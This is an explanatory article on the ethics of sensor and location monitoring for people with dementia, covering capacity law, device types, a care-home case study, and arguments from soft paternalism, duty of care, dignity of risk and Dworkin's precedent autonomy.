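# Safety monitoring and autonomy for people with dementia

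## What monitoring does and when it conflicts with a person's wishes

Dementia is a decline in at least two mental abilities, such as memory, attention, language, judgment or planning. Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. Dementia usually worsens over years, making the person more likely to fall, get lost or miss medication. Families and care homes respond by watching the person more closely, increasingly using sensors, and software to determine when to call someone. The Hustle's *How age tech is keeping grandma out of a nursing home* reports that, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people, 25% of caregivers of all kinds monitor relatives with apps, video, wearables or similar systems.

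Some people with dementia object to monitoring by pulling off a bracelet or telling the nurse to take the camera away. Others objected years earlier, when they could still argue the point, but no longer seem to mind. The illness makes such conflicts likely. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025) observes that the need for monitoring rises with the severity of dementia while the ability to consent to it falls. Someone then has to decide whose wishes count and, if the person's own wishes have changed, which of those count.

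### How dementia affects decisions

A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself end a person's right to decide. The legal question is whether the person has capacity, the ability to make a particular decision when it is needed. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks this ability if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice by any means. Ontario, Canada, has a shorter test. According to *Informed Consent to Treatment* (2026), guidance from Runnymede Healthcare Centre, a Toronto hospital, the person must be able to understand the information relevant to the treatment and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. Ontario law also presumes that everyone is capable unless there are reasonable grounds to think otherwise.

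Capacity depends on the decision, so a person can have it for one decision and lack it for another on the same afternoon. Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity, contrasts simpler choices with the decision whether to move into a care home. Cambridge Memorial Hospital (2023), another Ontario hospital, tells patients that capacity varies with the complexity and seriousness of the treatment, and that it can change over time with sedation or with conditions such as dementia and depression. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* notes that a lack of capacity can be temporary. For example, someone who cannot follow an explanation in the evening may be able to follow it in the morning.

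Such a test does not suit monitoring well, because what looks like one decision is several. A person with quite advanced dementia can judge whether a wristband is comfortable. It is far harder to decide whether to let a care home log one's position day and night, including in the bathroom, and pass the log to researchers. People without dementia find this hard too, because they have little sense beforehand of what living with a sensor will be like.

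When a person lacks capacity for a decision, a surrogate makes it for them. The surrogate is someone with authority to decide on the person's behalf, often a son or daughter, and is called a "substitute decision-maker" in Ontario. According to *Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care* (Liougas and Grigorovich, 2026), Ontario law requires surrogates to decide in the person's best interests while taking into account the person's prior and current wishes, values and beliefs. That wording does not rank prior and current wishes, so it leaves open what a surrogate should do when they conflict.

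A person's earlier wishes may survive only in a relative's memory, or the person may have made an advance directive, a statement made while they still have capacity about how others should treat them after they lose it. Directives can cover sensors as well as the more familiar questions of resuscitation and feeding tubes. In *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022) describe Let's Talk Tech, a web tool they built for a person with mild Alzheimer's disease to work through with a family member. It explains location tracking, in-home sensors, web cameras and companion robots, prompts the two to talk about each, and records whether the person wants it, does not want it, or wants it only on certain conditions. Experts the team consulted had suggested, for example, a way to pause a device for privacy. Of the 33 pairs who enrolled in the pilot,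 29 finished, and *LET'S TALK TECH* (Berridge, 2024) reports that all 29 ended up with a written summary of the person's choices. The summary is looser than a formal directive because the pair can edit it later and it is mainly meant to inform a future surrogate. The pilot shows that people in the early stages of dementia can form and record quite specific views about monitoring.

A person can express present wishes without a written document. Assent and dissent are acceptance and refusal shown through words or behaviour, whether or not the person has capacity. Holding out a wrist for the monitoring band can be assent, and turning away from it is dissent. Neither is consent or refusal in the full legal sense, which requires capacity, but both are evidence of what the person wants now.

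### What the devices record and whom they alert

The device partly determines how much of this evidence a carer sees. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 48 studies of sensors in homes and institutions. Fifteen used wearable sensors, 18 used ambient sensors, which are placed in the room rather than on the body, and 15 used both.

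**Bed sensors** sit under the mattress and use pressure to detect shifts in weight. Software uses these shifts to work out whether the person is lying or sitting up, and can estimate stages of sleep. If the pattern suggests that the person is about to get out of bed, the software alerts the nursing staff. The person cannot feel the sensor and has no switch to turn it off, but may notice that a nurse arrives each time they start to get up.

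**Location tags and GPS.** Location tags come as watches, bracelets or fobs. *Guiding the Ethics of Locator Devices in Dementia Care* (Howes, Denier and colleagues, 2026) describes two main functions. One shows a carer where the wearer is at any moment, and the other raises an alarm only when something happens, such as the wearer falling or leaving a "safe zone" drawn on a map. Outdoors, the device usually relies on GPS, and the alert may go to relatives or to a volunteer search organisation. Indoors, care homes can install a real-time location system, in which fixed receivers pick up signals from each resident's tag and staff see the positions on a screen. Positions stored over weeks form a record of the wearer's habits, which developers hope to use to predict falls or decline. The wearer can see and feel the tag, and can take it off unless the clasp has to be cut, but cannot see this record.

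**Cameras.** An ordinary video camera captures recognisable people, and staff can watch the picture live. An infrared camera records body heat instead, so it can spot someone leaving bed at night, though Lahr and colleagues warn that people and their activities remain identifiable. A depth camera measures how far away each surface is, and software can detect posture and activity from the resulting shapes without a picture of anyone's face. Where the data go matters as much as the type of camera. A camera that checks for falls on the device and stores nothing intrudes far less than one that streams to a screen in the nurses' room, where visitors may see it. The person in bed cannot tell the two apart by looking, and can avoid either only by leaving its field of view.

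A radar unit sends out radio waves and measures the reflections. It works in the dark and through clothing, and it can detect breathing and heartbeat as well as movement. Swiss nursing homes use it widely to alert staff when a resident falls or gets out of bed. It appeals on privacy grounds mainly because it forms no image. Lidar, which works similarly with laser pulses, has the same advantage. Both sensors are easy to forget about, and a resident cannot take them off.

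**Sound and movement at home.** The journalist Steven Blum follows his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away through Sensi, an AI device that listens throughout the house. *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises Blum's account, in which the device picks up coughs, toilet flushes and "even snippets of private conversations". The father agreed to it and found it "pretty weird" but "worth it", according to The Hustle. Neither account says that he has dementia, but Blum still wonders whether a man of his age can grasp what he agreed to. Other products use no microphones or cameras. *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families* (Schlosser, 2026) describes one from a former Microsoft executive whose mother-in-law had hurt herself in a fall and told no one. Its software learns a parent's routine from motion sensors and alerts the family when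 the routine changes.

People can refuse a wearable, if only crudely, by removing or resisting it. Kadem and colleagues list both behaviors, along with forgetting the device, among the obstacles to adoption, under the heading of compliance. One remedy they report is to build the sensors into socks, shirts and gloves. This solves a problem of missing data from an engineer's point of view, but it may also remove the only way a person with little speech had of saying no. Ambient sensors cannot be refused in this way. Lahr and colleagues note that once the equipment is running, the person's only control is to stay out of range, where that is possible.

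### The case of Mr Jenkins

*Ethical Tensions in the Use of Real-Time Location Systems in Dementia Care* (Liougas, Grigorovich and colleagues, *American Journal of Bioethics*, 2026) describes a case of such a veto. The case is a composite drawn from a project that installed a location system in a 20-bed hospital unit and a 128-bed care home in urban Ontario, so it can illustrate a conflict but not show how common the conflict is.

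Robert Jenkins is 83 and has lived with moderate dementia for three years. His care home, Sunny Meadows, has 100 beds on three floors. Staff know him as independent and fond of gardening. He walks a great deal, including to other floors and the balcony, and forgets to tell anyone where he is going. The main doors are locked, so he cannot leave the building, but staff often struggle to find him when his medication is due.

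The home installs a location system with wall-mounted beacons and wrist tags. The home wants to find residents faster, reduce paperwork, learn whether the stored data can guide care, and supply data to researchers developing clinical algorithms. An administrator contacts the residents' surrogates. Mr Jenkins's 60-year-old daughter is enthusiastic and consents at once. The tag has a button for summoning help, but the home has not connected it to anything. Staff get an hour of training, which does not cover what to say to a resident who refuses.

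At first Mr Jenkins admires the bracelet as his "new watch". Later he tugs at it, slides it off and leaves it in odd places. When staff put it back on and remind him about it, he frowns and shakes his head. They check for sore skin and find none. One afternoon, while he is tending potted plants, a staff member brings him the bracelet from his bedside table and says it is for his safety. He turns his back, shakes his head and clasps his hands together so that nobody can fasten it. His face reddens and his breathing quickens.

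The staff member has begun to feel bad about insisting and asks a colleague for advice. The colleague suggests putting the bracelet on the man's ankle, where he may notice it less. The staff member sits beside him, explains again in a soothing voice that the bracelet will help staff reach him when he needs them, waits until he relaxes, and fastens it around his ankle. He does not try to remove it and goes back to his plants.

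Disagreements about monitoring tend to start from the things that are unclear about this outcome. Nobody in the story assesses whether Mr Jenkins could decide about the bracelet himself, and Liougas and colleagues point out that his dementia did not necessarily make him incapable of it. It is also unclear what he was refusing. He plainly did not want to wear the bracelet, but he may also have objected to being tracked, if he understood that he was. The distinction matters in practice because other studies that Liougas and colleagues cite include men who refused a bracelet because it was pink, and a different colour would resolve that objection.

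Moving the bracelet to his ankle is the most ambiguous part. The calm explanation may have persuaded him, or he may have stopped objecting only because he could no longer see the bracelet, in which case his objection went unanswered. Liougas and Grigorovich take the second view in their retelling. They call the move a workaround and argue that his repeated refusal should have led the home to reconsider the bracelet with him and his daughter, instead of treating her single consent as permanent.

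### Earlier and present wishes in four combinations

The published case does not include what Mr Jenkins thought about tracking before he fell ill. If he had formed a view while he had capacity, and his daughter knew it, he could have been for or against tracking. His behaviour now could also suggest either acceptance or objection.

| | Accepts now | Resists now |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed then** | After his diagnosis he told his daughter that he would want staff to know where he was. He wears the bracelet all day and calls it his watch. | *Mixed case.* He told her the same. Now he drags the bracelet off, and he flushes and turns away when staff bring it back. |
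| **Refused then** | *Mixed case.* He wrote that nobody was ever to put a tracker on him. Now he likes his "new watch" and holds out his arm for it. | He wrote the same refusal, and he drags the bracelet off. |

If he agreed to the bracelet then and accepts it now, his wishes give no reason to remove it. Questions of scope remain, because wanting staff to be able to find him doesn't mean he agreed to share data about his movements with a software developer. If he refused then and resists now, his daughter may still want him to wear it, and the danger may be great enough to justify it, but she would have to argue from his safety rather than from his past or present wishes. This is a familiar conflict between protecting a person and respecting his will, though it can be bitter.

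The mixed cases divide people who all mean to respect Mr Jenkins's will. In one, he agreed to monitoring earlier but now resists it. His daughter can say that he foresaw this, weighed it when he was able to, and asked her to hold firm. The nurse who has to fasten the clasp can reply that the man in front of her is frightened and is telling her to stop. Following his earlier instruction means overpowering or tricking him, perhaps every day, but if they give way, a reaction that the illness may have caused overrides a precaution he chose for himself.

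The man who once refused the bracelet and now accepts it presents the reverse problem. Leaving it on does what he asked his family never to do, but taking it off deprives him of something he enjoys, and possibly of some protection, to honor a conviction he no longer remembers holding. A rule of removing the bracelet whenever the wearer shows distress would release only the first man, because the second shows none.

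It can be hard to tell which column a person belongs in. Mr Jenkins began in the left column, moved to the right, and appeared to move back once the bracelet was on his ankle. If Sunny Meadows had put radar on the ceiling instead, he would have had nothing to pull off, and staff might have counted him as accepting from the start. When a person does not know what a device is for, their not protesting is weak evidence of assent. In *INVESTIGATING ETHICAL DIMENSIONS AND TENSIONS WITH RESPECT TO THE USE OF RTLS*, Grigorovich, Harvey and colleagues (2024) studied the views of 47 residents, care partners and managers at an Ontario home with location tags. They found that residents were generally unaware of the system's purpose and more concerned with how the tags looked.

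The second mixed case is therefore easier to miss. When a resident fights the bracelet, staff have to stop and discuss what to do. If he wears it happily, or if the sensor is under his mattress, nothing in the daily routine would prompt anyone to look up what he once wrote.

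## The case for putting safety first

Many relatives and care staff would ask what could happen to Mr Jenkins if nobody knew where he was before they asked what he wants, or once wanted. Their worry often comes from something that has already happened. Dian Wurdock, an 88-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, walked out of her son's house in Michigan on a rainy night, barefoot and without a coat. Her son found her only because he happened to wake. According to KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera*, her daughter installed nine motion sensors around the house and linked them to her phone. "I needed to keep her safe, especially at night," she said.

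The strongest version of this view applies only when a person cannot understand a serious danger, monitoring would make harm less likely, and nothing gentler would work as well. Carers should then monitor the person. If the person objects, carers need not stop, but they should look for a device the person minds less.

Carers tend to put safety first. *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia*, a 2025 review of 31 studies, found that nursing staff rated residents' safety above their experience of freedom, and that relatives often ranked safety above privacy. For *Ethical perspectives on GPS tracking for people with dementia*, Strobl, Sakowsky and colleagues (2026) convened a citizens' jury of 17 people in Germany, who discussed trackers for 16 hours. Of the 13 jurors the researchers later interviewed, six firmly supported tracking. Four of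 those six had worked in care or looked after someone with dementia, and had held this view from the start. Their experience may have shown them dangers that other people underrate, but it may also have made them want relief from worry. The people being monitored have had less say. Of the 20 studies in the 2025 review that covered residents' views, 17 got them at least partly from someone else.

### Choices made without understanding

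One objection to monitoring people against their will is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with them for their own good. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg answers this objection in *Harm to Self* (1986) by distinguishing hard from soft paternalism. Hard paternalism, which Feinberg rejects, allows the law to protect competent adults from their own fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism allows interference only when self-endangering conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. In Feinberg's example, a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs suddenly seizes a butcher knife to cut his own throat. Others may stop him because what he does in this frenzy is not his "real choice".

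The argument also applies to dementia. Respecting autonomy means respecting the choices that are really a person's own, and a choice that comes from ignorance or derangement is not fully so. A woman who walks barefoot into the rain without knowing where she is going has probably not accepted the risk of hypothermia, because she is not thinking about it. A sensor that wakes her son therefore does not override any decision of hers about that risk.

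Feinberg wrote mainly about what the criminal law may forbid, and a care home that borrows his argument should also accept that it does not justify overriding people who still have capacity. *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia*, a study of three English homes, describes a resident who kept refusing a pressure mat that would alert staff when she stepped out of bed, even after she had fallen out and injured herself. The deputy manager respected her refusal because she could still make the decision, and said that people "are entitled to make a bad choice". Soft paternalism supports his decision. Nobody had checked Mr Jenkins's capacity, so soft paternalism would justify keeping the bracelet on him only while someone checked it.

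Even when a refusal is clearly nonvoluntary, the argument shows only that carers may override it. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes the soft position as the view that preventing nonvoluntary self-harm is always a good reason to interfere. Stronger reasons can still outweigh it. To justify fastening the bracelet, the staff would have to show that serious harm was likely, that the bracelet would reduce it, and that the struggle would hurt Mr Jenkins less than the harm itself.

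Feinberg does not make safety the guide for people who can no longer choose, either. The legal doctrine he cites lets the state decide for a man as he would have decided "if he were of sound mind". Under that doctrine, the carer would have to consider what kind of man Mr Jenkins was, and a man who valued his independence might have accepted the risk.

### What monitoring replaces

Carers should choose the least restrictive alternative, the measure that limits the person least while still dealing with the danger. A second argument from defenders of sensors is that this measure is often a sensor.

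Cameras may, for example, let staff check on residents at night without waking them. *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* draws on interviews with 16 Swedish care staff in late 2019. Before the cameras, staff checked rooms in person and usually woke residents at least three times a night. With a camera, they could see whether a bed alarm meant that someone was getting up or only that a blanket had slipped. They reported that residents slept longer, were less anxious during the day and needed fewer sedatives. One assistant nurse would have preferred a camera to repeated visits at home. A light sleeper might find a camera less intrusive than a nurse at the door. However, the researchers did not interview residents or measure their sleep, and one of the staff knew of someone who had hung a cap over the camera because they felt watched.

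Locked doors can also be hard on residents. *The Moral and Gender Implications of Measures Used to Modulate the Mobility*, a review of research in residential care, reports that people who want to leave but do not know the door needs a code can become agitated or withdrawn. Lahr and colleagues think sensors help autonomy most when they replace harsher measures such as physical restraint.

For people living at home, the alternative to monitoring may be moving out. Katigbak, Shenoy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Technology Use Among Caregivers of Homebound Older Adults*, spoke to 32 family caregivers in Houston, many of whom said that monitoring kept their relatives safe without a move to an institution. One disagreed and called tracking a "denigrating violation". Some families who want a care home cannot get one. Congdon (2026), in *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help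 Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?*, reports that more than 50,000 people are waiting for long-term care in Ontario. Without a sensor, people on that waiting list may be alone at home with nobody watching over them.

All of this depends on the sensor replacing the harsher measure. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* finds little evidence that tracking gives people with dementia more freedom of movement, and cites research in which tracking was used alongside locked doors and bed restraints. One of the English homes had introduced location tags partly to let residents move around more freely, but staff found them more useful for preventing fights between residents. At Sunny Meadows the main doors were locked anyway, so the bracelet didn't give Mr Jenkins anywhere new to walk.

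Monitoring can also replace something better, such as family visits. KFF Health News describes an English study in which a man who had visited his father every weekend began coming less often once his father wore a fall detector. The harsher alternative to monitoring may also result from how a care home is run. A home that says it must either film residents or wake them may already have decided how few staff will work at night. Anyone who defends a sensor as the lesser restriction should be able to say which restriction it will end, and should reconsider the sensor if that restriction continues.

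### The duty of care

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to protect someone from foreseeable harm. James Clark's death shows why carers take it seriously. He was 86, had dementia and was known to wander when he moved into Orchard House Nursing Home in Scotland on 30 March 2023. His family repeatedly warned the home about this risk, and the home assured them it had suitable measures in place. Two days later he tried the front door many times, got out unnoticed at about 6.18 pm, and stayed near the building for about 16 minutes before walking away. Searchers found his body in a stream on 3 April. Scottish Legal News' *Care home operator pleads guilty following death of resident* reported in November 2026 that the operator had admitted a breach of health and safety law and been fined £30,000.

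The safety-first view is most persuasive here because the home knew about the danger and had taken responsibility for him. An alarm on the door or on his wrist could have given staff 15 minutes to reach him. If he had pulled off a tag that afternoon, his dislike of it would have been a poor explanation to give his family.

The lack of a device was only part of the case against the operator, which had also failed to assess Mr Clark's wandering properly, pass the information to staff or supervise him adequately. CCTV footage showed him trying to open the door, yet he still left unnoticed. He needed someone to notice and respond, and a device helps only if it makes that more likely.

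In practice, the duty may protect carers as well as the person with dementia. In the focus groups behind *Families and professional caregivers views of using advanced technology to track people* (2010), carers put safety ahead of autonomy when they were responsible for the person, and did the reverse when someone else was. The person's interests are the same in both situations. Responsibility may make carers notice dangers that onlookers dismiss, but fear of blame would produce the same pattern. Staff in the English homes feared blame for accidents, although the researchers heard of no case in which staff had been blamed. Some managers in the 2025 review said that monitoring data could help defend a home against families' allegations of negligence. For *Developing Dignity of Risk Education* (2025), Murray, Gillis and colleagues collected more than 600 surveys from health staff in Nova Scotia,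 and most respondents named fear of liability as one obstacle to letting older patients take risks.

A care home can protect itself from accidents in ways that harm the resident. In *The provision of person‐centred care for care home residents with stroke*, a relative describes a man who could walk when he arrived at his care home, but whom staff now move by wheelchair, "for safety". If he loses the ability to walk as a result, that serious harm will not appear in the accident book. The duty of care should cover it, along with the distress of a resident forced to wear a tag. The statutory best-interests test in England and Wales also covers more than physical safety. Counting these harms makes the duty a better guide, but it then no longer automatically favours more monitoring.

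### The dignity of risk

The best-known objection to putting safety first comes from work with people who have intellectual disabilities. Robert Perske, who ran an association for disabled children in Nebraska, argued that reasonable risks should be part of disabled people's daily lives in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), a title in the language of its time. He thought overprotection kept them from growing, and warned of "a dehumanising indignity in safety". Murray and Durette (2025), in *Dignity of Risk Attuned Care*, apply the idea to people with frailty or dementia. They argue that carers can support these people in taking reasonable risks that fit their own values.

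*Supporting activity engagement by family carers at home* describes a carer named Lorna, whose husband would go out with the dog for perhaps three hours. She thought he was probably just wandering and "used to worry like hell", but she did not want to take "that little bit of independence" from him. The dog always brought him home. Everyone would have seen the result of her decision if a car had hit him, whereas hardly anyone would have noticed what he lost if she had kept him in.

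Defenders of safety can reply that the growth, courage and preparation for an unpredictable world that Perske wrote about all seem to require someone who can recognise a danger and learn from it. A young man who burns his hand while learning to cook may be more careful next time, but a woman with advanced dementia who nearly freezes outside may go out again the next night because she has forgotten. The firm supporters of tracking on the German jury argued similarly that people with dementia cannot assess the risks, so others have to limit their freedom within reason.

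The psychiatrist James Sabin supports the dignity of risk for people with dementia, but he also thinks understanding matters. In the discussion below his *Dignity of Risk* (2011), he said that a patient who pulls out an intravenous line may be refusing treatment or only reacting to an irritation. A physician replied that, near the end of life, pulling out the line may be the only way a person can still make a choice. Sabin agreed that carers should respect that choice if the patient appears to be making one, and accepted that it can be hard to tell a refusal from a reaction to irritation.

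This reply counters the idea that danger is good for someone who cannot perceive it, but it does not show that the activity is worthless. Lorna's husband could enjoy his walk without understanding the traffic, so it would be best to keep the walk and reduce the danger. A GPS tag might do that if he did not mind it. If he hated the tag, or if someone came to bring him home after every alert, he would be safer but lose much of what made the walk worth taking.

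The reply also leaves out people who still understand the trade-off between safety and privacy. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, some people with dementia said they would accept less safety to keep their privacy, which is an ordinary preference about risk.

### The verdict on the two mixed cases

Suppose Mr Jenkins agreed to tracking before his illness and now pulls the bracelet off. On this view, the home should keep monitoring him if he can no longer weigh the danger and the danger is serious. His earlier agreement strengthens the case, but the conclusion would be the same without it. His resistance is a reason to try another strap, a sensor under the mattress or, as the staff did, putting the bracelet on his ankle. The trouble of finding him when his medication is due would not be enough to justify monitoring. If monitoring upset him more than the likely harm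 would, putting his welfare first would mean stopping.

If he refused tracking in writing but today enjoys his "new watch", putting safety first still means leaving it on when the danger is serious. This is easier for the staff, since nobody has to hold his arm, but harder to justify. Soft paternalism permits interference with choices made without understanding, and he understood what he was refusing at the time. His daughter might say that he had not foreseen how often he would get lost, or how little the bracelet would bother him. Sometimes that will be true. If he had foreseen both and refused anyway, keeping the bracelet on for his safety overrules a competent decision for his own good, which is the hard paternalism that Feinberg rejected. The German jury generally favoured tracking, but it wanted a court to authorise it for people who could no longer consent and were a danger to themselves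 and others. It left open what to do when an advance directive conflicts with what the person wants now.

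## The case for following the person's earlier wishes

If Mr Jenkins refused tracking in writing, he was trying to decide the matter for a time when he could no longer argue about it. A care home that ignores his refusal because he now seems happy is treating him as if he never had the power to decide. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) that people do have this power, which he called precedent autonomy, the authority of a person's earlier, competent decisions over their later treatment. He developed the argument in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using a case that philosophers still dispute.

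### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a 55-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known" (quoted in *Losing persons*). *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) explains that Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now needs such treatment. Dworkin argues that her doctors should let her die.

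In the 1986 essay, Dworkin admitted that many people would be outraged if doctors let a patient die despite the patient's pleas to live. He allowed that doctors might be unable to refuse such a plea, and might have good reasons to give in. But he thought that giving in would violate the patient's autonomy, however kind the doctors' motives.

### The argument in steps

The first five steps below come from the 1986 essay and concern autonomy. The last two come from *Life's Dominion* and concern best interests.

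1. The person with dementia is the same person who made the earlier decision. Otherwise a directive would let one person control another. Dworkin accepted that many of his conclusions would fall if he was wrong about this.
2. Autonomy does not matter only because people know what is good for them. Dworkin calls that explanation the evidentiary view. It cannot account for the freedom to do what one believes is bad for oneself, such as smoking, or giving up a treatment so that someone else can have it.
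3. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. This is the integrity view. It explains why doctors let a Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion, even if they think the refusal a terrible mistake.
4. Someone with serious dementia can no longer shape a life in this way. Carers must still act in that person's best interests, but autonomy gives them no reason to follow the person's present choices.
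5. The earlier decision therefore stands, unless the person changed their mind while still competent.
6. Best interests include more than how life feels. Experiential interests are interests in pleasure, comfort and freedom from distress, such as the warmth of a heater on a cold day. Critical interests are interests in one's life going well by one's own convictions about what makes it good, and they matter more.
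7. People keep their critical interests after they lose the ability to think about them. Margo has no present opinion about hers, so her carers must go by the opinion she used to have. Her best interests therefore favour the directive too.

Most readers hesitate at step 5. Dworkin defends it with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But suppose the accident that made him need blood has also deranged him, and he will be appalled by the transfusion when he recovers. Dworkin thinks the transfusion would then violate his autonomy, even though he wants it at the time, because he is not competent to change his mind.

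This might seem right only because the man would later be horrified. Dworkin replies that doctors should give blood to a competent man who begs for it, even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow. Future regret is therefore not enough to require doctors to withhold blood. But this does not show that the deranged man's document would bind them if he were never going to recover, as in dementia.

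### Who can rely on an earlier decision

Dworkin's test of competence is whether someone can still see particular decisions as part of a life with a settled character, whereas the legal test of capacity applies to one decision at a time. People with mild dementia can pass Dworkin's test if their choices are fairly stable and fit the way they lived before. Mr Jenkins might pass, since his repeated refusals fit his known independence. If he does, his refusal is a new decision that replaces anything he said earlier.

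Dworkin also requires that the person actually made a past decision that anticipated their present circumstances. Relatives cannot meet this requirement by arguing that a refusal would have been in character. He thought most people with dementia had made no such decision, so precedent autonomy did not apply to them. Few people can have decided in advance whether to accept a radar sensor on their bedroom ceiling. A written summary from a tool such as Let's Talk Tech could count as a past decision if it covers the device.

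Without a record of what the person wanted, carers have to guess. Lahr and colleagues recommend asking relatives what the person would have wanted, but also think it justifiable to assume that patients would accept the storage and analysis of sensor data to maintain their health. On Dworkin's account, such an assumption may help carers judge someone's best interests, but it lacks the authority of a decision the person made.

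### Losing a value and giving it up

Defenders of directives have since focused on whether a person with dementia can change their mind. *Dilemmas in Implementing Advance Directives of Patients with Advanced Dementia* (Cantor, Choi and Young, 2025) describes a hypothetical 74-year-old former newspaper editor named Lee, who wrote an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment once she could no longer read and understand a newspaper. Five years later, she can no longer do so, but she enjoys music and television. She has pneumonia that an antibiotic would cure. She says, "I want to keep living," but her daughter asks the doctors to follow the directive.

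Norman Cantor, a legal scholar, agrees with the daughter. He thinks Lee could revoke her directive without any formality, but only if she could still weigh the values behind it. He also argues that if a patient like Lee had no directive and said she would rather die, doctors who thought treatment was good for her would treat her anyway. It would therefore be inconsistent for them to treat equally unconsidered words as decisive when she asks to live.

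Care homes face the same problem with monitoring. If staff refasten Mr Jenkins's bracelet because he does not understand what he is refusing, they cannot treat his pleasure in his "new watch" as permission. William Choi, who argues against Cantor in the same article, replies that letting Lee die against her will does irreversible harm, while breaking her directive does not. This reply is weaker against a directive that refuses monitoring, because a home can put back a camera it has removed, although a bad fall in the meantime may be irreversible.

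Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, defend such directives using a real case. In 2016 the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom they call Mrs Cornel. She had asked for this in writing when she was diagnosed, and had confirmed it a year before her death. A court acquitted Arends, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Wijsbek and Nys borrow a comparison from Govert den Hartogh, who also defends directives. Saul revoked his old values when he became Paul, whereas the old values of a person with dementia have only "disappeared beyond the horizon".

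If that is right, being content with dementia is not the same as having come to accept it. Someone who dreaded losing their mind, rather than suffering, would not be comforted to hear that they would be happy afterwards. But Mrs Cornel was not happy. Everyone Arends consulted agreed that she was suffering unbearably, so her directive conflicted with her present welfare far less than in Margo's case. Even so, she never said yes the three times Arends asked whether to help her die, and Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. A care home that hides a tracker in someone's shoe to follow their earlier instruction also has to deceive them.

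Jongsma (2020), in *Losing Rather than Choosing*, similarly distinguishes choosing new values from losing old ones. Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, illustrates this with Jongsma's example of an athlete who can no longer run after an accident and decides to care about other things. On Jongsma's view, a person with dementia makes no such choice and merely loses old values. Sergeant objects that people get most of their values from parents, schools and chance meetings rather than by choosing them, and others respect those values anyway.

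The dispute then depends on whether people with dementia can still hold values of their own, as Jaworska argues in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*. Carter, who thinks carers should sometimes overrule directives, suggests Dworkin could answer that people on a powerful hallucinogen may also express values, but would not want anyone to hold them to those values once the drug wore off. This comparison has the same weakness as the example of the deranged Jehovah's Witness, because the drug's effects are temporary, unlike those of dementia.

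### The eudaimonist critique

Even if Margo has not changed her mind, her happiness may matter more than steps 6 and 7 allow. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, calls Dworkin's position eudaimonist, after the Greek word for flourishing over a whole lifetime, because it ranks shaping one's life above short-term well-being. Byers finds the same priority in Cantor and in the philosophers Jeff McMahan and David DeGrazia. McMahan describes a period of dementia as "an excrescence dangling at the end" of a life.

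Byers does not object to people wanting to shape their lives, but argues that dementia does not spoil the life that came before it, so dying sooner does not protect it. Some discoveries do change what the past was worth. A woman who learns that her husband always led a double life learns that their marriage was not what she thought it was. Dementia brings a person's earlier life to an unwelcome end, but it does not show that anything in that life was false, so whatever was good in it remains good.

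Byers also draws on the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins, who holds that something can be good for people only if it improves their present experience or they value it at the time. On this view, dying would not be good for Margo, whatever she used to think.

This is a serious objection to the claim that following the directive is in the person's best interests, but it is much weaker against the argument from autonomy. Hawkins allows that there may be other grounds for following a directive. Competent patients may refuse treatment that would be good for them, so a right to refuse in advance does not depend on the refusal being good for them later. People who want carers to follow earlier wishes would do better to rely on that right and admit that following a directive can make someone worse off.

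### A camera nobody notices

Imagine a woman who guarded her privacy all her life and wrote, after her diagnosis, that nobody was to film her in her bedroom. Five years later her care home puts a camera there. She never looks at it, and she is as cheerful as before.

Monitoring may seem harmless. Lahr and colleagues conclude that sensors do not directly harm people, and note that patients barely notice many of them. Rebecca Dresser, a critic of Dworkin, thinks it makes no sense to claim that privacy or dignity affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients, according to *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*.

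The woman's family can answer with Dworkin's idea of critical interests. A lodger who secretly filmed her when she was 40 would have wronged her even if she never found out, because she cared about not being seen as well as not feeling watched. The filming now is therefore not made harmless just because she doesn't notice the camera. Someone who accepts Hawkins's principle may deny that removing the camera would benefit her, but by keeping it the home would still be overriding a decision she was entitled to make.

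Only some objections to a device express a conviction of this kind. Someone who refused a wristband because it itched had an experiential interest, and that reason no longer applies if the itching stops. Other objections are more fundamental. Some people interviewed for *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* disliked the thought of others knowing where they shopped or whom they visited. Mr Schwarz, who has dementia, worried about having to answer to other people for where he went. He predicted that a tracked man who kept going to the lake against instructions would "certainly be reproached afterwards".

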